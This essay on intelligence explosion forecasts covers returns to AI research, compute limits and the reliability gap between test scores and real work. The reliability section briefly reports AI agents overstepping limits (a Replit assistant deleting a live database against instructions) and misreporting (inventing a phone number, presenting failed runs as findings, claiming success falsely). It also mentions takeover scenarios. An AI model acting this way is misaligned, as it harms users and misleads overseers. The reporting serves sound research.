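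These estimates make an explosion plausible but not the default expectation. Most of the ranges include 1, and how one corrects for fixed hardware can move the central value from one side of 1 to the other.

### How fast and how large an explosion could be

Chan and colleagues calculate the speed-up implied by Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, which average 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β across the three fields. On these figures, each doubling of efficiency would multiply the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, so the next doubling would take 76 per cent as long. If the first took 4.5 months, nine doublings would take about 17 months. Progress would then be more than ten times as fast as today, so a year's progress at today's rate would take about five weeks.

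The speed of this result depends on an unusual value of λ, 1.4. A value above 1 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles their output, the opposite of what duplicated effort would cause. Halving both exponents would lower λ to a more usual 0.7 and leave r unchanged, but it would roughly double the wait, to between two and a half and three years. So even a reliable estimate of r would not determine how fast an explosion goes.

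The calculation is conservative in another respect, because it starts from today's pace and leaves out any sudden increase in labour. Elsewhere in the paper, Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone could run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers, assuming expert-level AI costs no more to run than current systems. They get this range by dividing the amount of text OpenAI's computers can generate in a day by the amount an AI system generates on a task that would take a person one working day.

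Davidson and Houlden built a fuller model for Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). The model combines an initial jump, a value of r and a ceiling on how good software can get. The value of r falls towards zero as software approaches the ceiling. They derive their median for r from the image-recognition figure in five steps.

| Adjustment | Effect | Resulting r |
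|---|---|---|
| Starting point: image recognition | | 1.4 |
| Cheaper training also makes AI more capable | × 2 | 2.8 |
| Improvements after the main training run | × 1.45 | 4 |
| No growth in computing power for experiments | × 0.75 | 3 |
| No new scale of hardware to exploit | × 9/16 | 1.7 |
| Easy ideas used up by 2030 | − 0.5 | 1.2 |

The final figure is close to the first only because large corrections in opposite directions nearly cancel. The third correction, for fixed computing power, is especially open to dispute. Davidson and Houlden cut r by only a quarter, partly because the most important experiments are as large as the training of a leading model, and growth in computing power has never let companies run many more of those. Ho and Whitfill cut r by two-thirds. Using their cut instead lowers the final figure to about 0.5, well within the range where progress fizzles out. Davidson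 and Houlden allow for this much doubt by letting r range from 0.4 to 3.6.

To estimate the initial jump, Davidson and Houlden imagine replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. Labour rises 900-fold, but progress speeds up much less because computing power stays the same and some work is duplicated. A simple economic model gives a speed-up of 15x. Another study asked five AI researchers for an overall figure, and their average answer implied 10x for software. Davidson and Houlden use a range of 2x to 32x, with a cautious median of 8x because weaker AI will already have found some of the easy improvements before full automation.

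The limit on efficiency gains is the most speculative part of Davidson and Houlden's estimate. They suppose that the first AI able to automate all AI research will need about 10^28 arithmetic operations for training, while a person learns over a lifetime with roughly 10^24. Matching human efficiency would therefore be about a 10,000-fold gain. They expect much more room for improvement beyond that, since human brains face biological constraints and people spend little of their lives studying AI. In total, they estimate that efficiency could improve by between 6 and 16 factors of ten. They admit to a fair amount of guesswork, and the largest gain they found on record is a factor of 100 in three years.

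Davidson and Houlden ran the model many times with different values and got about a 60 per cent chance that software alone will compress at least three years of AI progress into one. Three years is roughly the time from GPT-2 to ChatGPT. The chance of compressing ten years or more into one is about 20 per cent, or 32 per cent when they let AI speed up research gradually before full automation. They do not have much faith in the exact numbers.

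The smaller of these outcomes does not require r to be above 1. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has supplied half of recent progress, so three years of overall progress means six years of software progress. The median jump of 8x would deliver more than that if it lasted for a year. Eth and Davidson give a similar example with r = 0.7. If software efficiency doubles in the first month, each later doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the last, yet efficiency still grows about 30-fold in under a year. Slowing progress could therefore still look very fast to people living through it. r matters more for whether the total goes on to reach ten years' worth of progress or more.

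AI 2027 is towards the fast end of this range. By a rough calculation, Davidson and Houlden's model gives a 20 per cent chance of an explosion faster than the median forecast behind the scenario. That forecast depends less on r than on guesses about how long unaided human researchers would need to build superhuman AI, shortened to allow for the speed-up from AI. A low value of r would weaken the case for the forecast but not refute it, because r does not determine the size of the initial jump.

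### What past software progress consisted of

All the estimates of r assume that past efficiency gains came from researchers looking for new ideas. In a post for Epoch AI, Ho argues that this is largely a mistake. He guesses that the computing power needed to train an AI system to a given level falls tenfold each year, with a plausible range of 2x to 50x. At 10x a year, the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 would amount to a millionfold gain, but the two designs do not look different enough to account for it.

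Better data probably explains much of the gap. Developers once trained models on raw web pages, but now filter the text heavily, generate some of it with AI and tailor it to the tasks they care about. One company that supplies training data had revenue of over $1 billion. Ho also cites DistilBERT, a small model trained to imitate a larger one. It kept 97 per cent of the larger model's abilities and took 3 per cent as much computing power to train, not counting the training of the larger model.

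A count of papers or authors leaves out most of the work of producing data. If spending on data grew faster than the number of researchers, effort grew faster than the estimates assume, and the estimates of r are too high. But automated researchers could also produce data. Ho thinks an explosion might be possible just by building better environments for AI to practise in, though he doesn't know how far this would go.

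The other explanation is that some ideas save more computing power in larger training runs, so companies gain more from an old idea simply by buying more hardware. Ho describes an experiment in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that compared the transformer with an older design, the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in a training run of 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient in one of 3 × 10^16. At 10^23 operations, close to the size of leading training runs, the extrapolated total gain exceeds 20,000-fold. Most of it comes from the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of data.

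An explosion on fixed hardware could not draw on this source of progress. AI researchers would have to find new ideas that help at the existing scale, and the historical record may contain fewer of these than the estimates of r imply. However, the experiment used at most 10^18 operations, so the 20,000-fold figure is an extrapolation across five orders of magnitude. Scale also does not explain why models kept improving during a year in which training runs hardly grew. Ho thinks better data explains that more easily.

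Davidson and Houlden make some allowance for scale in their fourth adjustment, which compares gains at a fixed level of performance with gains at the moving frontier. But they base the size of this adjustment on image recognition in the 2010s, and the effect could be much larger for language models.

Some estimates of r for language models may also be too low, because they assume that software improves 3x a year. If Ho's 10x is right for the same period, the growth rate of software, and with it r, is about twice as high. Ho isn't sure that his figure applies to that period, because progress may have sped up recently. Overall, he considers an explosion less likely than he did before, but he still sees about a 15 per cent chance that software improves 100,000-fold in a single year.

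### Limits outside the system

A measurement of r would not change Narayanan and Kapoor's position, because they place the decisive bottlenecks to building and deploying powerful AI outside the system. In the guide to AI as Normal Technology, they write that self-improvement is a crux for Scott Alexander of AI 2027 but not for them. They also believe that the field is nowhere near self-improvement, and that it may be unusually bad at finding new approaches once the current one stops producing progress.

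Bottlenecks to deploying AI have different consequences here from bottlenecks to building it. The research equation covers how much AI research a given amount of computing power can do. It has no term for hospitals, courts or users' habits, so r could be well above 1 while all of these changed slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore right that no value of r would refute their claims about deployment.

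Bottlenecks to building AI do affect r. If AI systems could not improve past some point without learning slowly from the real world, adding more of them in a data centre would achieve less and less, and r would drop below 1. Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore making a prediction about research as well as adoption. If progress kept accelerating inside a company, on roughly constant hardware and without new data from outside, that would be strong evidence against their prediction.

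## Compute, training time and other limits on the speed-up

Labour is the only input in the research equation. A real company also needs chips for experiments, time to train each new model and some way to keep millions of AI researchers from repeating one another's work. Depending on their strength, these limits could prevent an explosion, cap its speed or merely delay it.

### Computing power for experiments

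Researchers usually have to test an idea for training AI to know whether it works, and testing takes computing power. Sceptics argue that, past some point, additional AI researchers would only wait for the same chips. Better-designed experiments would help for a while, but ideas get harder to find, so each advance takes more experiments than the last.

Tom Davidson sets out a precise version of this objection in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), in order to argue against it. It uses the constant-elasticity production function, with which economists describe how labour and machinery combine in a factory. For AI research the formula is:

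Y = [α × C^ρ + (1 − α) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of software progress, C is computing power and L is research labour, all measured relative to today, so each starts at 1. α is the weight on computing power, and ρ (rho) determines how easily one input can replace the other. The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − ρ). With computing power fixed, adding labour can raise Y without limit if ρ is zero (an elasticity of 1), but only up to a ceiling if ρ is negative (an elasticity below 1).

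The ceiling is the value Y approaches when C is held at 1 and L grows without limit. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks to zero, which leaves Y = α^(1/ρ). With equal weights (α = 0.5), the ceiling is 0.5^(−5) = 32 for a ρ of −0.2 and 0.5^(−2) = 4 for a ρ of −0.5. The table also shows the pace for two finite amounts of labour.

| ρ | Elasticity | Pace with 1,000x labour | Pace with 1,000,000x labour | Ceiling |
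|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 2.0x | 2.0x | 2x |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 3.8x | 4.0x | 4x |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 4.9x | 5.6x | 5.7x |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 10x | 24x | 32x |
| −0.15 | 0.87 | 13x | 46x | 102x |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 18x | 109x | 1,024x |
| 0 | 1 | 32x | 1,000x | none |

As Davidson understands them, economists' estimates of ρ for other industries run from −1.2 to −0.15, which caps the speed-up at between about 2x and 100x. Epoch AI made the sceptical case using an estimate of −0.4 for American manufacturing, at which no number of AI researchers could make software progress even six times faster. With equal weights, Agent-4's fiftyfold speed-up in AI 2027 requires ρ to be above −0.18, near the top of the economists' range. Even at −0.15, it would take more than a million times today's labour.

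A ceiling on speed also limits the total gain, because ideas keep getting harder to find after extra labour has stopped helping. Suppose, generously, that labour is unlimited from the first day, software efficiency now triples every year, and β, the exponent for ideas getting harder to find, is 0.5. Under a ceiling of 32x, efficiency would rise about a thousandfold in 21 months before progress slowed to today's pace. Under a ceiling of 4x, it would rise 16-fold in about 16 months. If efficiency simply kept tripling every year, those gains would take 6.3 and 2.5 years respectively. A ρ of −0.2 therefore rules out self-sustaining acceleration but still allows a large and sudden jump.

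### Whether experiments must grow with the models

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity for AI research itself and worked out what an explosion requires at each elasticity. The conditions below use the notation of the research equation, where λ accounts for duplicated effort.

- Above 1, λ must exceed β, which is the familiar condition that r is above 1.
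- At exactly 1, λ multiplied by labour's weight must exceed β. If λ is 0.7, β is 0.5 and the weights are equal, the product is only 0.35, so progress slows down even though r is 1.4.
- Below 1, β must be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible, because human researchers alone could then set off an explosion.

Whitfill and Wu examined how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between computing power and labour from 2014 to 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages in those years, and the companies bought far more of it per employee, as would be expected if it easily replaces labour. Across 27 company-years, the estimated elasticity of substitution was 2.58.

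Whitfill and Wu then changed one assumption to reflect the possibility that useful experiments must grow with the leading models. The relevant measure is then the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, meaning experiments close in size to its largest training runs. This version gave an elasticity of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, at which extra researchers without extra experiments would add nothing.

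The same spending supports both answers because computing power got cheaper relative to wages, while near-frontier experiments got more expensive because models grew faster than computing became cheaper. Companies spent a growing share of their money on both. Buyers do this with something that gets cheaper if it is a good substitute for labor, and with something that gets more expensive if they cannot replace it.

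Neither estimate is secure. Because they lacked data, Whitfill and Wu assumed that research used a third as much computing power as training in every company and year. The exact fraction does not matter, but if it changed over the decade, both results could be wrong, and the second could be badly wrong because the assumption holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant. The first estimate rests on better data, but adding the size of training runs to its model changed the result, which should not have happened if the model were right.

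### The case for a high ceiling

Davidson thinks ρ for AI research most likely lies between −0.2 and 0. He gives little weight to estimates from other industries because they come from data in which the ratio of labour to machinery varied only about twofold, while an intelligence explosion would raise it by several orders of magnitude. Those estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. In a survey that Forethought cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that AI progress would speed up sixfold if every researcher were as good as the best employee instead of the median one.

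Estimates over longer periods also give values of ρ closer to zero, perhaps because firms eventually find ways of working that suit the inputs they have. Factories take years to do this, but fast-thinking AI researchers might do it in days or weeks. They could run smaller experiments and extrapolate, stop unpromising ones early, or improve the software around a finished model. Davidson argues that only one such approach has to work.

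He also disputes that near-frontier experiments are the scarce input. The number of these experiments the world could run has fallen over the past ten years, because training runs grew faster than the total supply of AI chips, yet algorithmic progress did not slow. This is hard to reconcile with an elasticity near zero. Better algorithms also let a company run more experiments at a given level of capability. In Whitfill and Wu's second model, this gain cancels out because better algorithms raise the frontier by the same proportion. The disagreement depends on whether small experiments remain informative as the leading models grow.

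Davidson's weakest argument is that the ceilings implied by the economists' figures are too low to believe. He considers anything under 10x implausible, based on his own reasoning and on conversations with AI researchers about what they could do with abundant help. Nobody has tried working with such help, and he concedes that a sceptic could simply accept a low ceiling. He puts the chance of an explosion despite limited computing power at 10 to 40 per cent. He defines an explosion as at least a 100,000-fold rise in effective training compute (which combines hardware and software efficiency) within a year and without new hardware.

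### The time each round takes

A better training method has no effect on a model's abilities until someone trains a model with it. Ord calls the time needed for one round of the feedback loop its generation time. The research equation omits generation time, so efficiency in that equation can reach infinity on a definite date. If every round takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number of rounds fit before any date, and each adds a finite amount, so efficiency stays finite.

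For the curve to become vertical, the generation time must approach zero quickly enough for infinitely many rounds to fit into a finite period. Rounds of two years, one year, six months and so on meet this condition, since they add up to four years. If the rounds instead lasted a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year and so on, their total would grow without limit. How much AI improves in each round hardly affects this result.

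Ord thinks it highly unlikely that rounds of improvement can become arbitrarily short. Developing a new way of making chips takes decades, and improving pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a vast amount of data, takes months. AI can redesign a model's scaffold, the software around it, in seconds, but Ord expects the gains to run out quickly if the model itself stays the same. He finds it plausible that growth would accelerate while automation shortened the rounds, become exponential at a fast rate once they could get no shorter, and then level off.

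Fast exponential growth could still leave society little time. If each new model takes three months to train and uses software three times as efficient as the last, efficiency rises 81-fold in a year. With a tenfold gain each round, it rises 10,000-fold.

In the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, software improvements used to take effect without retraining. In mid-2026 the group began to simulate the leading company's training runs explicitly, which made the forecast takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely. Brendan Halstead suspects that the model omits other delays of this kind, so in a quarter of his simulations he sets a minimum of six months between the Automated Coder and AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

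The same forecasters also adjust their estimates toward a faster takeoff, because their model leaves out AI's effect on chip research and production. Halstead caps takeoff at two, five or ten years in three-quarters of his simulations, and Eli Lifland shortens the model's takeoff overall, mainly for this reason.

### How much research can run in parallel

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, drops the assumption that unlimited labour immediately brings unlimited progress. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over. The effective amount of research therefore depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers and equipment or the means of dividing up and recombining their work.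 Trammell calls these means parallelization technology. One example is software that lets a team of AI agents work on a single project.

AI research is hard to divide for two reasons. Many computations in an experiment have to wait for earlier ones, so more chips let researchers run more experiments at once but do not shorten any of them. Researchers must also learn from each other's results and avoid duplicating each other's plans. Copies of one model can share code and experiment logs without years of training, so the switch from people to AI might bring a large one-time gain in coordination. But the copies also share biases, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

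What happens after full automation depends on how fast parallelization technology improves.

- If it keeps up with the growth in research inputs, the usual models hold.
- If it improves more slowly than research inputs but faster than the technology under study, an explosion still happens, but later.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation can raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

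On this account, an r above 1 is necessary but not sufficient for an explosion driven by growing numbers of AI researchers. Trammell notes that AI could also speed up research by becoming more intelligent, which does not depend on the number of AI researchers. Researchers have barely studied how fast parallelization technology improves. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem for a fixed period, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and recording the group size at which extra agents stop helping.

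### Work that AI speeds up unevenly

AI may be much better at some parts of research than others. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows how this could produce a growth spurt that soon ends. If training a model involves two equally expensive processes and AI can improve only one of them, AI could at most halve the cost of training, by making that process free. Further work on it would then achieve nothing. Some processes also have little room for improvement. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

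They expect AI to help most where checking a result takes little time and compute, as in making a finished model run faster, and less in designing new architectures. Progress could therefore accelerate in narrow abilities such as programming and mathematics while broader abilities improved more slowly. A narrow system might still discover something with wide effects, such as a way for models to learn from little data.

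Cunningham and colleagues also roughly estimate whether the feedback is already strong enough to sustain itself. They multiply three quantities, and the feedback sustains itself if the product is above 1.

1. The return to research compares growth in software efficiency with growth in research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, which gives a value of 1.
2. The response of research to capability is the percentage rise in research effort for each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. This is the least certain of the three.
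3. The response of capability to software is about 6.5, which means that a tenfold gain in efficiency adds about 15 points.

For the product to exceed 1, each extra point must raise research effort by about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Studies at that time had found no clear benefit from AI. If AI has since made researchers four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff estimated, each point has added about 9 per cent, because 1.09^16 is roughly 4.

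This suggests that self-sustaining acceleration had not begun, but the evidence is weak. The 9 per cent is an average over a period in which the gain per point was probably rising. The threshold also depends heavily on how fast software improves. With Ho's estimate of tenfold a year, the return to research would be 2.1 instead of 1, and the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent, below the observed figure. Acceleration may also be further off than the calculation suggests, because staff probably overstate the help they get and human labour is only one input to research. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing spent on internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months, so research effort may now be growing faster than the calculation assumes.

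In a note for METR, two of the economists, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, call the calculation very loose. They find no overwhelming evidence that any one bottleneck would stop the acceleration, and they cannot rule out a rapid and long acceleration.

### Waiting for more chips

Some algorithms may be of little use without larger training runs. In the usual model, capability equals software efficiency multiplied by training compute, A × T, so better software can make up for a shortage of chips indefinitely. Cunningham and colleagues contrast this with an extreme alternative in which capability equals min(A, T) × T. If T stays at 10, capability cannot exceed 100, even if A rises from 10 to 1,000. Automated researchers might then know how to build a far better model but have to wait for the hardware to train it.

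The truth probably lies between these models. Many past improvements worked better in larger training runs, but companies may have looked for such improvements because they were buying more chips. If the supply of chips stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for methods that help at the existing scale. Data could impose a similar limit if automated researchers cannot produce enough of it, since better filtering of pretraining text seems to give only a one-time gain.

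More capable AI can also relieve the shortage of hardware, because it earns money to buy chips and can help design better ones. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network of industries in which research in one makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research everywhere. Growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas, even if the software loop alone is too weak. In one simple simulation, automating all software research and only 5 per cent of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks do not change the conclusion if tasks are automated fast enough.

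The 9 per cent estimate by Cunningham and colleagues implies that the software loop has about 0.6 of the strength it needs, so the economic loops would have to supply the other 0.4. Nobody has measured whether they do. AI companies already use their growing revenue and investors' money to buy chips, but these loops are slower than changes to software and can meet political resistance. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects.

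### What each limit would do to an explosion

| Limit | Effect if it is strong | Effect if it is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for experiments | Prevents self-sustaining acceleration and caps the initial jump | Slows only the late stages |
| Training time | Delays each round by months | Rules out infinite growth, but little else |
| Parallel research | Prevents acceleration, though growth may be faster than today | Delays an explosion, or has no effect |
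| Tasks that AI cannot speed up | Ends the acceleration after a short spurt | Delays it until AI learns the tasks |
| Algorithms that need larger training runs | Caps capability until more chips arrive | Steers research towards methods that suit existing chips |

Caps on the speed-up matter more to the takeover story than delays do, because they shrink the leader's advantage. If the speed-up were capped at 10x, OpenBrain's two-month lead in AI 2027 would be worth 20 months of ordinary progress instead of about eight years. If it were capped at 6x, the lead would be worth one year. AI might still surpass people under either cap, but the leading AI's closest rivals would be much nearer to it in strength.

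## High scores and unreliable work

The models of a research speed-up count AI systems as researchers who finish their tasks. AI systems can fill that role only if they are reliable enough, which depends on how consistently they succeed and how bad their failures are. A system can beat experts on average and still be unfit to replace them, because its rare failures may be very damaging or someone has to check all its work to find them.

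### How rare errors add up

Suppose a task takes 100 steps and a single wrong step spoils the result. A system that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time has a 0.99^100 chance of completing the task, or about 37 per cent. At 99.9 per cent per step, the chance is about 90 per cent.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
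| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

If a system makes a tenth as many errors, it can handle tasks ten times as long. On a test of single steps, though, that improvement can raise the score by less than one point, from 99 to 99.9 per cent.

The same arithmetic applies to METR's time horizons, which are the task lengths at which systems succeed only 50 per cent of the time. If errors occur at a constant rate, a system with a horizon of 16 hours, the minimum METR gave for Claude Mythos Preview, succeeds 99 per cent of the time only on tasks of up to about 14 minutes. It might therefore still need supervision on jobs much shorter than 16 hours.

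Real errors are less regular than this. AI agents notice and repair many of their own mistakes, which makes long tasks easier than they appear in the table. But if an agent misunderstands the request at the start, every later step can be wrong even if the agent carries it out well.

### When checking and retrying help

Checking can remove most of the problem. In the example above, if a check catches nine in ten errors and the system redoes each step that fails, the chance of completing all 100 steps rises from 37 to 90 per cent, because only about a tenth of the errors remain. Checking only the finished result also works if the check is accurate. If each attempt has a 37 per cent chance of success, five independent attempts give a 90 per cent chance of at least one good result, and ten give 99 per cent.

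Making repeated attempts and checking the results helps only if checking takes much less effort than doing the work. The attempts must also fail for different reasons, since a system that has misread its instructions will probably misread them again. The first mistake must be reversible too. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database although its instructions forbade it. An AI attempting a takeover would have a similar problem, because a failed attempt would alert everyone else.

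Often nobody can say in advance exactly what a good result is. *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, by Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, describes an example. An Anthropic researcher spent about $20,000 having Claude write a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions a computer can run. It could compile the core of the Linux operating system and passed most of the standard tests, but users complained that, as first installed, it failed on "hello world", a beginner's first program. Kapoor and colleagues trace many such complaints to qualities that are hard to specify, such as how easy software is to maintain.

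### What the two camps make of test scores

In the joint statement of November 2025, both camps thought a single AI system might match or beat experts on all the main benchmarks by 2027 or 2028. They disagree about what this would mean. As Lifland and colleagues explain, Narayanan and Kapoor believe these benchmarks have poor construct validity, meaning they do not measure what people think they measure. A system could fix software bugs better than any person and still be unable to do a software engineer's job. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years.

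AI 2027 accepts that the gap between scores and usefulness is important, but estimates that it is smaller. It treats some benchmarks of research and programming tasks as important evidence of how soon AI research will be automated.

Neither the AI 2027 camp nor Narayanan and Kapoor would be very surprised if AI still could not reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029. A human travel agent might choose an inconvenient flight, but would not book one to London by accident. An AI system might get lost on the airline's website, book nothing and report that it had succeeded. The AI 2027 camp thinks developers could plausibly fix such flaws within five years and probably will within ten, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to take much longer.

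Ten years is consistent with the forecasts of the people who wrote the scenario, even though it is set in 2027. Their median dates for strong AGI, which is by definition at least as reliable as top humans, were 2030, 2033 and 2035 at the time.

Kapoor and colleagues argue that benchmarks overstate ability because a computer can grade only precisely specified tasks, and developers can train a model on any task specified that precisely. But benchmarks can also understate ability. An agent may fail only because a website requires users to prove they are human. Few testers can afford to spend $1,000 on each of several hundred tasks, so scores may not show what an agent could do with that budget.

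### Code that passes tests, and agents that run twice

METR (2026) measured the gap between scores and usefulness for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from open-source software projects. An automatic grader runs tests on each proposed code change. METR asked four maintainers, who decide which changes to accept into three of these projects, to review 296 changes written by five AI models. Most of the changes had passed the tests, and the maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written them. To check the maintainers' consistency, METR also showed them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and they approved only 68 per cent of these.

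Even after an adjustment for this inconsistency, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Some of these were merely untidy, but others broke other code or did not solve the problem. METR does not conclude that AI is incapable of acceptable work, because each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their code after a review. The newest model tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is now more than a year old. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommends replacing the benchmark because its material has increasingly leaked into training data.

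Rabanser and colleagues, including Narayanan and Kapoor, examined whether reliability had improved as fast as accuracy. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 airline customer-service requests. Each model attempted every task five times under identical conditions and then again under altered ones.

| Aspect of reliability | How they tested it | What they found |
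|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Ran the same task five times | Models often fail at tasks they have shown they can do |
| Robustness | Reworded the instructions, changed data formats, made tools fail | Most models cope with faults and new formats, but many still stumble over rewording |
| Predictability | Compared each model's confidence with its results | Confidence now matches average success better, but on general tasks models have not become better at telling their good answers from their bad ones |
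| Safety | Counted broken rules and rated the harm | Newer models break fewer rules; wrong charges and refunds are the most common fault |

Over 24 months, overall reliability improved moderately on the customer-service tasks and barely on the general ones. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall score and report it separately so that good averages do not hide rare disasters.

Part of the flat trend may come from how consistency is measured. The score for each task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. A model scores 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. If a model improves from zero successes in five runs to four, its score drops from 1 to 0.36, although employers would prefer the improved version. Inconsistency is also less of a problem where results are easy to check, because a model that fails once may succeed on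 the next try.

The most recent models in the study were Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Newer models seem to fail in different ways. Mollick (2026) finds in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that Claude Fable 5.2 still falls well short of people in parts of many tasks, but no longer because of simple errors or invented facts. The remaining weaknesses are harder to describe, and probably harder to check for.

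### Tests on real jobs

CRUX, a group of 17 researchers that includes Narayanan and Kapoor, tests AI on long, messy real-world tasks, partly to give early warning of new abilities. In its first experiment, an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 had to write a deliberately simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The agent also had to publish a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and get the app through Apple's review, with people stepping in only where Apple's rules required it or the agent got stuck.

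The agent built and submitted an app for breathing exercises in 45 minutes for about $25, and Apple approved it ten days later. The whole experiment cost about $1,000 because the agent checked every five minutes whether Apple had replied.

Kapoor and colleagues report that the agent made two errors. It could not find login details that it already had, so a person had to help. It also invented a phone number for Apple's reviewers instead of asking for the real one. Apple approved the app anyway, so checking only whether it was in the store would not have revealed the invented number. The researchers found it later, when they read the agent's logs.

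The Remote Labor Index covers a much wider range of work. It measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. According to Scale AI, a data company that helped create the index, 46 per cent of the failed submissions were below professional quality, and 36 per cent were incomplete or unusable, with truncated videos or empty folders. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 reached 41.3 per cent. Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored about 21 per cent.

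A sixteenfold rise in about a year is hard to reconcile with the view that AI will take many decades to match professional work. But Fable 5.2 still fails on most projects, and a client who cannot tell in advance which ones will fail has to check them all.

Epoch AI tested AI models on tasks its own staff do. In the October round, six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders used the standards Epoch applies to its employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the requirements on average.

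That does not mean AI could take over 65 per cent of the work. Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every one of these tasks if an employee had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22 per cent of the runs produced nothing. It then presented the empty runs as a key finding about the models. To catch such an error, a reviewer has to understand the experiment nearly as well as the person who should have run it.

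In the November round, Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. Models also preferred their own output to better human work, so they may be poor at checking their own work where no automatic test exists.

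A model can have a high average score and still finish few tasks. On a sales benchmark from the software company Rox, most leading models averaged 85 to 91 per cent but fully completed only about 30 per cent of the tasks, according to EconoTimes' *Rox’s Revenue Bench Finds Leading AI Models Fully Complete Only About 30%* (2026). The number of requirements in each task could explain the gap. If a model has an independent 88 per cent chance of meeting each of ten requirements, it meets all ten only 28 per cent of the time.

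Automation can therefore come suddenly even when scores rise gradually. A model that improves from 65 to 95 per cent may still need a person to review everything, but the last few points can make the reviewer unnecessary. Epoch has already dropped one task, making basic charts, from its test because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right the first time, and the group now partly automates that step in its daily work. So the small economic effect of today's AI is weak evidence that the effect will stay small.

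### Proofs of open problems

The same generation of models that cannot reliably design a clear chart has solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. In November 2026 a proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, a question about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, on the invariant subspace problem, which is roughly whether every well-behaved transformation of an infinite-dimensional space keeps some smaller part of that space within itself. Claude proved that the answer is no by constructing a counterexample. The blog *Matemáticas y sus fronteras* reports that Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument and that a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

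There were other such results that autumn. Linford (2026), in *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles*, reports that a research system running on an unreleased Anthropic model proved a 2008 quantum computing conjecture by the third day. An OpenAI system produced a proof about Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind the forces inside atomic nuclei. OpenAI has not released the written version, which is 1,147 pages long. But physicists it appointed have affirmed the computer-checked version, according to Linford (2026), in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work*.

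In November 2025 both camps expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, although the AI 2027 camp only barely agreed. In mathematics this forecast failed more than two years before that date. It could still hold for sciences that need laboratories, and people probably chose most of the problems the AI solved. But these proofs show that AI can do more than recombine what people already know how to do.

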